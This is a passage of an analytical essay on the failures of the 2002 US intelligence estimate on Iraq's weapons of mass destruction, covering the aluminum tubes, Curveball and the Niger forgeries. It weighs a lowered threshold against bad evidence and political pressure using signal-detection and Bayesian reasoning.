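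The tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined them for the CIA and found that they would work, but inefficiently. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the aluminum machines to make one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department noted that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run so many. CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was ideal, and that its earlier centrifuges had also had thick aluminum walls. They had a fair point about Iraq's limits, though one of the old designs they cited had never worked beyond a pilot plant.

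The tubes Iraq was trying to buy had the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as the tubes in its Nasser 81 rockets, and Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996 that it used the same alloy in those rockets. The Energy Department published the measurements in August 2001, but the ground center's two main rocket analysts did not know them. In September 2002 the center still called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were rocket casings. That same month a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

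Iraq was demanding more precise manufacturing than a rocket seemed to need, which did count against rockets. But the precision it demanded was lower than its earlier centrifuges had required, so this hardly favored the CIA's centrifuge explanation. The WMD Commission concluded that an even-handed reading of the evidence available in 2002 would have favored rockets.

In the NIE, most agencies still called the tubes and Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment program. All this equipment also had ordinary industrial or military uses. The agencies also pointed to activity at suspect sites and to signs that Iraq was reassembling its nuclear scientists. The commission thought the other evidence did not make a persuasive case without the tubes.

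The reports about Niger mattered less to the agencies' judgment than their later fame suggests. In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports of a deal for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore. After Vice President Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he had taken to mean uranium. Most analysts found the original reports more believable after this, but the State Department's analysts drew the opposite conclusion.

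The agencies wrote in the body of the NIE that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake", but they did not list this among their reasons for believing that the nuclear program was under way, and they left it out of the key judgments at the front. They had not yet seen the documents behind the reports. An Italian journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome on October 9, eight days after the agencies approved the NIE. The documents were crude forgeries, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The State Department's intelligence bureau had doubts about them that month, but the CIA did not examine them closely for months. President Bush cited British intelligence about uranium from Africa in his State of the Union address in January 2003. On March 7 the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that the documents were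 fakes, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's otherwise severe *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that, until the documents arrived, it was reasonable to think that Iraq *might* be seeking uranium from Africa. The word "vigorously" is harder to defend, and a CIA nuclear analyst later regretted that he and his colleagues had not qualified the sentence.

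### One man's laboratories

The judgment on biological weapons rested mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer who had asked for asylum in Germany. American officials code-named him Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports of his claims that Iraq had fitted out trucks as laboratories for making biological agents. The German service that questioned him would not let the Americans interview him. The Pentagon's service thought analysts should decide whether to believe him and did not try to check who he was or whether he could have known what he reported.

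The agencies became more alarmed as soon as his reports arrived. During 2000 they revised an earlier worldwide estimate and wrote that Iraq had set up a "large-scale, redundant, and concealed" capability for making biological agents, a phrase that reappeared word for word in the NIE two years later. They became more certain, however, that Iraq had gone on to use this capability. In December 2000 they wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested it had, but that they could not confirm this. In October 2001 the CIA's weapons center judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In late September 2002 Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. In the NIE, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

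The agencies received very little new evidence about the laboratories between their cautious wording and their confident one. They attributed their claims about the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources," but besides more reports from Curveball, they had only one report each from three other informants. The Pentagon's service declared one of these informants a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, so analysts still used it. Another took back his story in 2003. Curveball's many reports amounted to little more than one witness's account, and they were worthless as evidence if he was lying.

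There were also reasons to doubt him. An American officer who met him in May 2000 observed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had told the Americans that he spoke none. In 2001 satellite photographs showed a wall across the path that his trucks supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of what he reported but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

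Around the time the agencies were finishing the NIE, a representative of the German service warned a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. The division chief passed on the warning but did not think it very important, because he could not imagine that the whole case rested on one man. That December, members of his division argued against relying on Curveball but lost to the weapons center's analyst, who found Curveball's account detailed and technically sound. Tenet and his deputy deny that anyone warned them before Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew all his reports that May. He had described a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers, but according to travel records he was not in Iraq at the time.

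### Trucks and drones

The agencies changed their assessment of chemical weapons the most, and they changed it last. In December 2001 the CIA was still describing what Iraq could make if ordered to. By October 2002 the agencies believed that Iraq was producing mustard gas and three nerve agents, and they had raised their estimate of the stockpile from at most 100 tons to between 100 and 500 tons. They based the new upper limit mainly on the size of the stockpile before the Gulf War and on how much Iraq could deliver. In the same sentence as the new estimate, they admitted that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

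The evidence that Iraq had resumed chemical weapons production was mostly photographs. From the spring of 2002, analysts saw tanker trucks of a type that had carried chemical weapons in the 1980s at about eleven ammunition depots and other sites. They took the trucks as a sign that chemical munitions were present, and the number of trucks as a sign that Iraq had already issued the munitions to its forces. From this they concluded that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. Each step depended on the one before it, and the first was weak because Iraq also used these trucks to carry water and fight fires.

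The apparent increase may not have been real either. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and began a concentrated effort in March 2002, the same month analysts started to notice the traffic. Al Musayyib, one of the most suspicious sites, had not been photographed regularly before. Many of the analysts did not know that coverage had changed, so they may have mistaken the effect of closer surveillance for a change in Iraq's activity. Increased surveillance also makes the terrorism figures after 2001 hard to interpret.

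The agencies rated six informant reports of renewed production moderately reliable and none highly reliable. One report described a castor oil factory that could be used to make the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so the analysts assumed that the source had meant both. Curveball's account of mobile laboratories swayed some chemical analysts who had doubted that Iraq had a large stockpile. One chemical analyst at the CIA later said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological warfare] confidence". Curveball therefore influenced the high-confidence judgments on both biological and chemical weapons.

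The judgment on drones was based partly on Iraq's admission that before 1991 it had tried to convert a MiG-21 fighter into a pilotless aircraft to spray biological agents. Analysts thought that a later project with a Czech training jet had the same purpose, and that the small drones Iraq was building by 2002 were its successors. Only one informant had reported that the small drones were meant for chemical or biological weapons.

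The new element in 2002 was the danger to the United States. An Iraqi purchasing agent abroad had ordered autopilots along with software containing topographic maps of the fifty states, and the agencies wrote that this "strongly" suggested an interest in American targets. The agent said he had not understood the package and had ordered the maps in case the system needed them. While the agencies were completing the NIE, a CIA analyst found an old version of the supplier's website that supported his account. Several CIA analysts wanted to soften the wording, but their concerns reached Tenet only after the final meeting, and he left it unchanged. The president repeated the warning in a speech on October 7.

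This is also the only warning the agencies softened before the war. In an estimate they approved in November, they described what the drones could do and no longer inferred a plan from the maps. By early March 2003 the CIA was telling policymakers that it was an open question whether Iraq had meant to buy the maps.

### Dissents, and three weeks in September

Three agencies put disagreements on record. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research saw evidence of only a limited effort to preserve nuclear skills and equipment, and no compelling case for a full program. It declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. It accepted the Energy Department's technical view of the tubes, and added that the order was too large and too poorly hidden to be for a secret nuclear project. In an annex, it called the African uranium claims "highly dubious".

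The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, because of the magnets, the scientists, the suspect sites and the reports about uranium from Africa. It was the only agency to give the uranium reports much weight. The Air Force's intelligence director judged from the small drones' size that they were primarily for reconnaissance. The dissenters on the tubes and the drones were the government's own specialists. The key judgments contain no dissent about the chemical or biological weapons. The agencies were most confident in those judgments, though the evidence for them was no better than the evidence for the disputed ones.

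One of the State Department's analysts also did not believe that the drones were for biological weapons, but he did not join the Air Force's dissent. When Senate investigators asked why, he attributed this to the speed of the process.

The agencies produced the estimate in about three weeks, when one normally takes three to six months. Between September 9 and 17, 2002, four senators asked for it to inform the debate on whether to authorize a war, and Tenet gave the order by September 12. The officers in charge assembled a draft from existing papers, circulated it on September 23, discussed it with the agencies' analysts in a single day on September 25, and had it approved and printed on October 1. Estimates normally go to outside experts for review, but this one did not. The vice chairman of the council that produces estimates told the Senate committee that the outsiders would only have been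 "an amen chorus".

*The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, says two CIA analysts thought the sentence at the front stating that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons should have begun with "we assess" or "we judge", as the body of the NIE allowed. Part of the move from "could have" to "has" was therefore careless editing, and anyone who uses the agencies' wording to measure their threshold will overstate the shift somewhat. Most of the change was not careless editing, since the same analysts would have kept their conclusions and the high confidence was deliberate. The committee did not think that more time would have corrected the fundamental errors.

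The public saw a still firmer version. On October 4 the CIA released a white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, based on the same judgments. It left out many instances of "we judge" and "we assess", along with the admission that the agencies had little specific information on the chemical stockpile. It said that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists were the Energy Department's nuclear experts. It omitted the Air Force's case about the drones. To the sentence on Iraq's means of delivering biological agents, it added that Iraq could potentially use them against the American homeland. Members of Congress could read the classified text before they voted to authorize force a week later, but the public had only the white paper.

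### What was in Iraq

After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent a large team of inspectors, the Iraq Survey Group, to find the weapons. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. The rocket program best explained the aluminum tubes, although some details remained odd. For example, in the months before the war Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories for the same rockets. The inspectors attributed the strict specifications for the imported tubes largely to engineers who feared their superiors and wanted to look effective. They found no sign that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, but they found a record from May 2001 of a Ugandan businessman who had offered some to the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi. The embassy turned him down because of the UN sanctions.

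Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and probably the rest of its bulk agent within the following year. UN inspectors supervised the demolition of its last large biological weapons plant in 1996. Two trailers that American officials had taken for Curveball's laboratories were for producing hydrogen. Iraq had also destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, and the only ones the inspectors recovered were left over from before then. The small drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. The agencies had been right about the missiles that exceeded the UN range limit and wrong about the Scuds.

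The WMD Commission wrote in the covering letter to its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. Before the inspectors reached their verdict, the Senate Intelligence Committee had compared the NIE with the reports available at the time. It found that most of the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". This criticism is more useful for studying thresholds because it would stand even if the inspectors had found weapons.

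The inspectors also found a possible reason why honest informants could mislead. Saddam Hussein still intended to resume chemical work once the sanctions ended, and only a few of those closest to him knew of some of the decisions to destroy the stocks. Iraqi generals and senior defense officials believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons to defend Baghdad, though none of them had any actual knowledge of one.

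## Was the Iraq error a lower threshold, bad evidence or political pressure?

The Iraq estimate was a single false alarm, and nobody can identify the cause of a false alarm from the alarm alone. When the earlier watcher with a d′ of 1.5 lowered its threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, it caught more threats, but its false-alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 31%.

Now suppose the threshold stays at 1.5, but informants invent stories about harmless countries, as Curveball did, making every harmless case look worse by one standard deviation. Real threats look the same as before. False alarms again rise to 31%, but the watcher still catches only half of the threats, and its d′ falls to 0.5.

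| | Before | Lower threshold | Fabricated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 84% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 31% | 31% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Either change makes a false alarm about a harmless country 4.6 times as likely, so the false alarm rate does not show which one occurred. Response bias is also a poor guide here. When the reports are fabricated, it falls from 0.75 to 0.25 even though the watcher has not changed its rule, because the midpoint between the two curves has moved.

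The hit rate would separate the two explanations, but calculating it requires a list of real weapons programs and a record of which ones the agencies caught. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by a British Committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler, came closest to providing this. Besides Iraq, it covers Libya, Iran, North Korea and the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The committee judged all four to be successes to some degree, but it acknowledged that it had picked cases it could discuss because intelligence had helped to expose them, so the sample leaves out the misses.

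Political pressure is harder still to isolate. Dropping the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 makes sense for a watcher if a miss becomes about 4.5 times as bad. An analyst may see a miss as that much worse because he imagines another 3,000 dead, or because he imagines explaining to the vice president why he gave no warning. Both motives produce the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. So can a stronger prior belief that Iraq has weapons, which acts like a higher base rate. Only documents and testimony can separate these causes, helped by comparisons between agencies that saw the same reports or worked under different governments.

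### The burden of proof

The best evidence of a low threshold comes from the analysts' own accounts. The WMD Commission concluded that they had reversed the burden of proof, requiring proof that Iraq had no active weapons programs. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they could not imagine concluding that Iraq was *not* rebuilding its nuclear program unless a very well-placed and reliable human source had told them so. The agencies had no such source, so under that standard even an Iraq with no nuclear program would have led to a warning, almost regardless of what else they collected.

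Washington's official position was that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed, and the commission thought the agencies should have kept their own, more objective standard. Analysts said they also leaned toward the worst case because they expected a war and knew American troops would have to face whatever weapons Iraq had. The commission also blamed the atmosphere after September 11.

Leaning toward the worst case can be sensible. The British panel thought it would have been irresponsible "in the highest degree" to send soldiers into battle on the assumption that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons. But the right threshold depends on the response, as it did with Cheney's 1% rule, and it should be far lower for issuing gas masks than for invading. Officials used the agencies' single estimate for both decisions.

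The Committee of Privy Counsellors found something similar in the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes Britain's equivalent of a National Intelligence Estimate. The JIC assessed Iraq's nuclear program thoroughly and considered alternative explanations. For chemical and biological weapons, it used "a different burden of proof" and tended to infer that banned programs existed. The panel called these assessments "over-cautious", by which it meant too ready to warn.

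The contrast that the panel found is weaker evidence for the September 11 explanation than it looks. The same committee was assessing the same country in the same years, so a general fear of another catastrophe should have affected all its papers, especially the nuclear ones, because missing a nuclear weapons program would be the worst mistake. But the subjects differed. Factories can use the same equipment and chemicals to make pesticide or nerve agent, so a harmless chemical industry looks much like a weapons program. Iraq had also used chemical weapons before. Poorer evidence and a stronger prior belief would each produce the same contrast.

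### One set of reports, two readings

Australia provides a better test because two of its agencies read the same intelligence. The Office of National Assessments (ONA) reports to the prime minister, and the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) serves the military. *The Accuracy of the Assessments*, a chapter of a parliamentary committee's 2003 report, compares the two. Both agencies had told the committee that they differed little, but it found that DIO stayed skeptical throughout, while ONA's assessments became more assertive and less qualified on September 13, 2002.

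Their reports on the mobile laboratories show the difference. In April 2002 DIO wrote that it had no definitive evidence of them, although the circumstantial evidence was mounting. In March 2003 it still said that confirmation would require finding the trailers with the equipment inside. ONA wrote of "recent indications of the possible existence" of such plants in early September 2002, but by December it stated that Iraq hid many of its weapons activities in mobile or underground facilities. ONA also advised caution about the aluminum tubes on September 20, but seemed to have forgotten that advice by December 19.

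Since the reports were the same, they cannot alone explain why one agency hardened its view. A lower threshold at ONA is one possible explanation, but the agencies also differed in how they treated weak evidence. The number of reports on Iraq had risen tenfold from the beginning of September, and 97% of them came from foreign partners, mostly untested. Just before the war, the agencies classed only 22% of the new intelligence as "tested". DIO noted that some of the information came from Iraqi opposition groups that might want to mislead, while ONA, in the committee's view, relied more on the number of reports. An agency that discounts doubtful informants is better at telling signal from noise, so part of the gap between the two was probably a difference in skill.

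The Australian Parliament describes ONA's assessments from February 2000 to September 2002 as qualified, so ONA kept its caveats for a full year after the September 11 attacks. It dropped them the day after President Bush demanded at the United Nations that Iraq disarm. The committee found the change so sudden that ONA might, "at least unconsciously", have been responding to "policy running strong", a passage quoted in The Strategist's *Iraq lessons learned*. ONA's head denied knowing of political pressure on American analysts. The committee thought this disingenuous, since ONA knew about the disputes in Washington and could tell from the president's speeches which side had won.

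DIO, a skeptical agency with the same reports, was also wrong about Iraq, though less so and with much less certainty. It believed that Iraq probably still had some chemical or biological munitions, perhaps in poor condition.

### Reports that should have been thrown out

After the war, Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, rechecked its five main human sources on Iraq's weapons. One had reported with authority on some subjects but on others had passed on what he heard in his circle. Another had relied for important claims on an informant whose word was open to doubt. MI6 withdrew a third source's reports. It continued to trust the remaining two, whose reports had been less alarming about chemical and biological weapons than those of the others. The errors therefore mostly overstated the threat, as in the example of the fabricated reports.

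A watcher who knows that its evidence is corrupt should require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. In the example, a watcher who weighs misses against false alarms as before would have to raise its threshold from 1.5 to 3.5, and would then catch only about 2% of real threats. With evidence that poor, it should hardly ever raise an alarm based on the reports alone. The agencies did the opposite because they did not know how bad the reports were.

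The British panel traced part of the problem to budget cuts in the 1990s, which had weakened MI6's checking of its sources. Officers asked agents with a good record on one subject about matters well outside it. Because sources were scarce and demand was urgent, MI6 also trusted untried agents more than usual. One such agent's report arrived in September 2002, in time to influence the dossier that the British government published on the 24th. The JIC took it as confirmation that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons. MI6 never showed the report to the defense ministry's experts because it considered the source too sensitive, and it withdrew the report in July 2003.

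Giving untried agents more credence lowers the threshold one step earlier, when a service decides whom to believe. The analysts who receive the reports then do worse at telling threats from noise, even if their own threshold has not moved. To that extent, "bad evidence" and "lower threshold" describe the same mistake at different stages. The CIA may have made things worse in early 2002 by telling its officers around the world to look for information on Iraq's weapons. Jervis points out that people told to look for something are more likely to find it, whether or not it is there. British intelligence worded its questions about a suspected German weapon neutrally during the Second World War for this reason.

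Betts blames the Iraq error mainly on bad evidence, and sees it as a failure of collection more than of analysis. In a passage quoted by The American Interest, he wrote that the agencies' judgment was "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available". But he thinks the agencies sounded far too sure.

*Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, recalls that David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, blamed the failure on a lack of agents inside Iraq and on pressure to draw conclusions from inadequate intelligence. SIPRI objects that plenty of other information was available, because UN inspectors worked in Iraq for four months before the war. That is a good argument against the agencies' conduct in early 2003, but it is weaker against Betts, because the inspectors had not yet returned when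 the agencies approved the estimate in October 2002.

A better reason to doubt Betts is that the agencies had already discarded some of the evidence that Iraq had no such weapons. According to the WMD Commission, several human sources said before the war that it had none. One said Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Intelligence officers took such statements for disinformation. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995 and told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological stocks, but the version that reached the public was that the programs continued. Jervis cannot explain why the agencies gave so little attention to what Kamel actually said.

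### How an empty search became a sign of guilt

The agencies discarded these reports because they were already convinced that Iraq had weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors for years, so it was reasonable to start by assuming that it still had them. The WMD Commission criticized analysts for letting this assumption harden until they fitted the facts to it. Jervis makes the same point about Iraqi deception, which he says the agencies treated as a fact when it was a hypothesis they needed to test. One CIA memo cited years of fruitless searching by UN inspectors as a sign that Iraq's biological production units were "well hidden". When Saddam agreed to let inspectors back in, the agencies judged that he was confident he could fool them.

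Under Bayes's rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, an empty search can leave the probability that Iraq has weapons almost unchanged, but it can never raise it. This is because a search is certain to find nothing if there are no weapons, and at most nearly certain to find nothing if Iraq has weapons and hides them well. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has weapons, and inspectors make ten independent searches that all find nothing. If each search had a 20% chance of finding any weapons that existed, his estimate should fall to 30%. If Iraq were so good at hiding them that each search had only a 5% chance, his estimate should still fall to 71%.

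When analysts use a strong prior belief once, as a starting point, it works like a high base rate and properly lowers the threshold. But if they use it again to interpret each new report, it makes harmless behavior look suspicious and so reduces discrimination. For example, analysts took Iraq's secretive purchases through front companies as a sign of a weapons program, but Iraq also bought ordinary goods that way because of the UN sanctions. The secrecy was about as likely with a weapons program as without one, so it provided almost no evidence either way.

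Jervis thinks this plausibility explains the failure better than any single report does. He also thinks chance played a role. The agencies would probably have said much less about biological weapons without Curveball, and they might have been far less definite about the nuclear program if a different CIA analyst had examined the tubes. He thinks the most reasonable estimate in 2002 would have been that Iraq probably had active programs and a small stock of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. That estimate would still have been a false alarm, though a less certain one.

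### Did policymakers push?

The political scientist Joshua Rovner makes the fullest case that political pressure shaped the estimates. Rovner (2012) attributes the Iraq estimates to a "complete collapse" in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers. In an earlier essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), he dates the change to the summer of 2002. Until then, he argues, analysts were candid about how little they knew, and policymakers tolerated their doubts. Afterwards, officials asked the same questions repeatedly, and some analysts suspected that they wanted a particular answer. Estimates for policymakers became more alarming and lost most of their caveats.

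Rovner's best example is the chemical stockpile. The agencies raised their upper estimate from 100 tons to 500 with no new information about its size, so better evidence cannot explain the change. Other judgments fit his dates less well. The CIA had already decided in 2001 what the tubes were for, and Curveball's reports had begun in 2000. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) was more guarded, saying the same shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers.

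The official inquiries rejected the charge that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The WMD Commission questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them said it had not. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization agreed after confidential interviews, although he thought that the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history because they had to produce so much, for so long, for such senior readers. In Britain, the Committee of Privy Counsellors found no sign that officials' policy aims had influenced the JIC's judgments.

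These findings rest heavily on what analysts say about their own motives, which people judge poorly. The Energy Department's representatives told the WMD Commission that nobody had pressed them to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. One of them added that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding it. His remark is about as close as the record comes to an analyst describing the consequences of missing a threat, but it leaves open whether he feared an Iraqi bomb or the White House's anger.

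Paul Pillar, then the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, is often cited in support of Rovner's view. The holder of that post told the commission that there was a "zeitgeist" among analysts, formed partly by the growing conviction that war was inevitable, but that he did not see how they could have reached a different conclusion from the intelligence they had. Pillar later argued in print that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that analysts who sense a steady political preference tend to lean toward it, perhaps without noticing. These positions are compatible, because politics might have affected the strength of the analysts' conclusion but not its direction.

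Jervis expected to find politicization but largely agreed with the inquiries. As far as he could tell, every foreign intelligence service, even in countries that opposed the war, believed that Iraq had active programs. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors and had no reason to please Washington, later wrote that his gut feeling had been the same. Jervis reasoned that if services free of American pressure made the same mistake, pressure was not needed to produce it.

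That agreement was less independent than it seems. The services shared reports, and sometimes analysis, without naming their sources, and the WMD Commission warned that one informant's claims, reported by several countries, could therefore appear to confirm each other. This weakens the argument that the evidence was good. The error could still have happened without political pressure, because bad reports can also mislead a government that does not want a war.

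Canada is a more serious problem for Jervis's argument. It shares intelligence closely with the United States, Britain and Australia, yet the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success* recalls that Prime Minister Jean Chrétien said the reports he was seeing did not support the American claims. Alan Barnes of Carleton University studied the Canadian assessments after the government released some of them and found them largely correct, the news site paNOW reported. He thought the most notable difference from other countries was the lack of political pressure. One country is a small sample, and Canadian analysts may also have begun with different assumptions. But Canada had close access to its allies' intelligence and did better, so the reports available to the allies did not make the error unavoidable.

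Jervis also compares the agencies' judgments on Iraqi weapons with their judgments on al-Qaeda. The administration wanted evidence that Saddam was working with bin Laden. Officials asked about it repeatedly, contradicted the agencies in public, and set up a unit in the Defense Department to look for connections. The agencies acknowledged senior-level contacts but held that they had no credible evidence of a working partnership or of an Iraqi role in September 11. They also saw no significant chance that Saddam would give al-Qaeda his weapons. If the agencies were changing their judgments to please the White House, they should have changed these too.

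The same comparison counts against the September 11 explanation. The agencies had missed an al-Qaeda plot, so if fear of another miss had lowered their threshold everywhere, it should have been lowest for reports that a state was backing al-Qaeda. Terrorism analysts were more willing to see a link than the Iraq specialists, who thought a partnership with religious extremists made no sense for Saddam. This difference fits the idea that each office has its own threshold. Pressure and fear may sway analysts mainly when their prior beliefs already point the same way, as they did on weapons. Jervis accepts part of this, since he thinks Vice President Cheney's certainty could have swayed analysts who were unsure of their own judgment.

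According to a well-known British memo, the head of MI6 returned from Washington in July 2002 and reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Jervis thinks he meant the supposed link with al-Qaeda, because British and American agencies already agreed about the weapons. The memo therefore does not help to decide what caused the error in the weapons estimate.

Jervis and Rovner nearly agree about the last months before the war. UN inspectors found no active chemical, biological or nuclear weapons program at the sites they visited, including one that the agencies had considered a key biological facility, and they saw the aluminum tubes in use as rocket parts. Neither the American nor the British agencies reconsidered. Rovner argues that they had published their conclusions and could not retreat without publicly admitting error. Jervis suspects that people stopped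 examining the evidence once they saw that the war was coming. When one officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims, his superior answered that "this war's going to happen regardless" of what Curveball had said. This episode is the best evidence that politics affected the work on weapons, but it helps explain why the agencies refused to withdraw their alarm more than why they raised it.

### A civil verdict presented as a criminal one

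Jervis argues that the agencies were overconfident because they implied that the evidence was good enough to convict Saddam in a criminal prosecution, when it was good enough only for a civil suit. A civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not, while a criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, which people often put at around 95%.

The watcher example shows how far apart these standards are. Suppose the watcher is judging a country with a record like Iraq's and starts with even odds. Evidence at exactly 1.5 is about three times as likely from a country with weapons as from one without, so the probability of weapons rises to 75%, which is enough for a civil verdict. To reach 95%, the evidence would have to be at 2.7.

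A watcher who reports degrees of confidence therefore has several thresholds, one for "possibly", another for "probably" and a higher one for "almost certainly". An agency can set the first two correctly and still set the last one too low. This seems to describe the Iraq estimate fairly well. Jervis and Betts both think "probably" was justified, but the agencies wrote, with high confidence, that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons.

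Some of the excess certainty was accidental. Analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying over the doubts, which the WMD Commission calls "layering". If a conclusion depends on three steps and each has a 70% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 34% chance, but a reader who sees only the last step may think it has a 70% chance. The commission also found that the agencies stated twice in the estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program before admitting, on page 13, that they knew less about the program than they had before the Gulf War. The President's Daily Brief was worse, because some of its headlines were more alarming than the text beneath them and it attributed claims to multiple sources when they rested very heavily on one.

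Before the estimate was finished, top officials also received reports that the analysts did not see, from a highly placed Iraqi who was apparently the foreign minister, Naji Sabri. Tenet later said that these reports had strengthened his confidence. Accounts of what Sabri said conflict, and a former CIA division chief said that Sabri denied that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories.

In Britain, some of the certainty came from the prime minister's office. Alastair Campbell, the prime minister's press secretary, sent the JIC's chairman sixteen suggestions for the public dossier of September 2002, most of them to strengthen weak wording. The chairman accepted many. One suggestion concerned the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Campbell thought the word "may" in the summary was too weak. The Australian committee, which reviewed the British evidence,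 noted that he had not seen the underlying intelligence. The dossier did not make clear that the claim referred to short-range battlefield weapons.

Overstated confidence does a different kind of harm from a low threshold. Officials who hear "near-certain" when the chance is 75% don't get to decide whether 75% is enough for a war. The Committee of Privy Counsellors recommended allowing assessments for military planning to keep using a lower burden of proof, provided that they stated this plainly and later papers repeated the warning. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had already given such a warning in its paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which it described as deliberately aggressive in drawing connections. The estimate on Iraq's weapons carried no such warning.

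## Was it September 11 or the surprise of 1991 that lowered the threshold on Iraq?

The analysts who worked on Iraq's weapons had already missed a threat ten years before the September 11 attacks. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been working on several ways of enriching uranium at once and had been, in a phrase the WMD Commission quotes, "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected". No other country's intelligence service had known how far the program had gone.

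The commission calls the 1991 surprise a "humbling discovery" that influenced American assessments throughout the 1990s and afterwards. Philip Bobbitt, a law professor who once directed intelligence programs at the National Security Council, describes a second shock in *How proof became a burden* (Dawn, 2004). In the summer of 1995, he writes, UN inspectors were weeks away from clearing Iraq when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and told them about programs they had not found. Bobbitt thinks that after Iraq fooled them a second time, the agencies stopped asking for evidence that it had weapons programs and began asking for proof that it had dismantled them for good.

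That would put the reversal of the burden of proof six years before September 11. The CIA's nuclear analysts gave the WMD Commission a similar explanation. They said they could hardly imagine clearing Iraq because it had hidden its nuclear program successfully in the past and had recently bought equipment. In the commission's account, they did not mention September 11.

### Learning and overlearning

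Jervis calls this pattern overlearning. People who have been badly wrong try not to repeat the mistake, and so tend to make the opposite one. After 1991 the agencies were unlikely to overlook an Iraqi weapons program, but they were prone to read too much into what they saw. Their dealings with Iraq during the inspections reinforced the lesson. Iraqi officials admitted to activities only when inspectors confronted them with direct evidence, and moved records out the back door while inspectors came in the front. Analysts also knew that the Soviet Union, which had hidden its own biological weapons program from the West, had trained the Iraqis.

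Some of the change was ordinary learning from the surprise of 1991. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a secret weapons program. If he believes his agency would detect 80% of such programs, finding nothing should lower his estimate to 17%. If he then learns from a surprise like that of 1991 that the agency would detect only 30%, finding nothing should lower his estimate only to 41%. The surprise therefore justified a large revision, but it did not justify treating missing evidence as a sign of a program.

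The lesson also went out of date. The agencies had missed Iraq's nuclear program when no inspectors there had the power to search. Inspectors then worked in Iraq for seven years, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and that its ability to restart it had declined since. After Kamel defected, Iraq became more cooperative and disclosed more about its past nuclear work, but the agencies were growing more distrustful of it.

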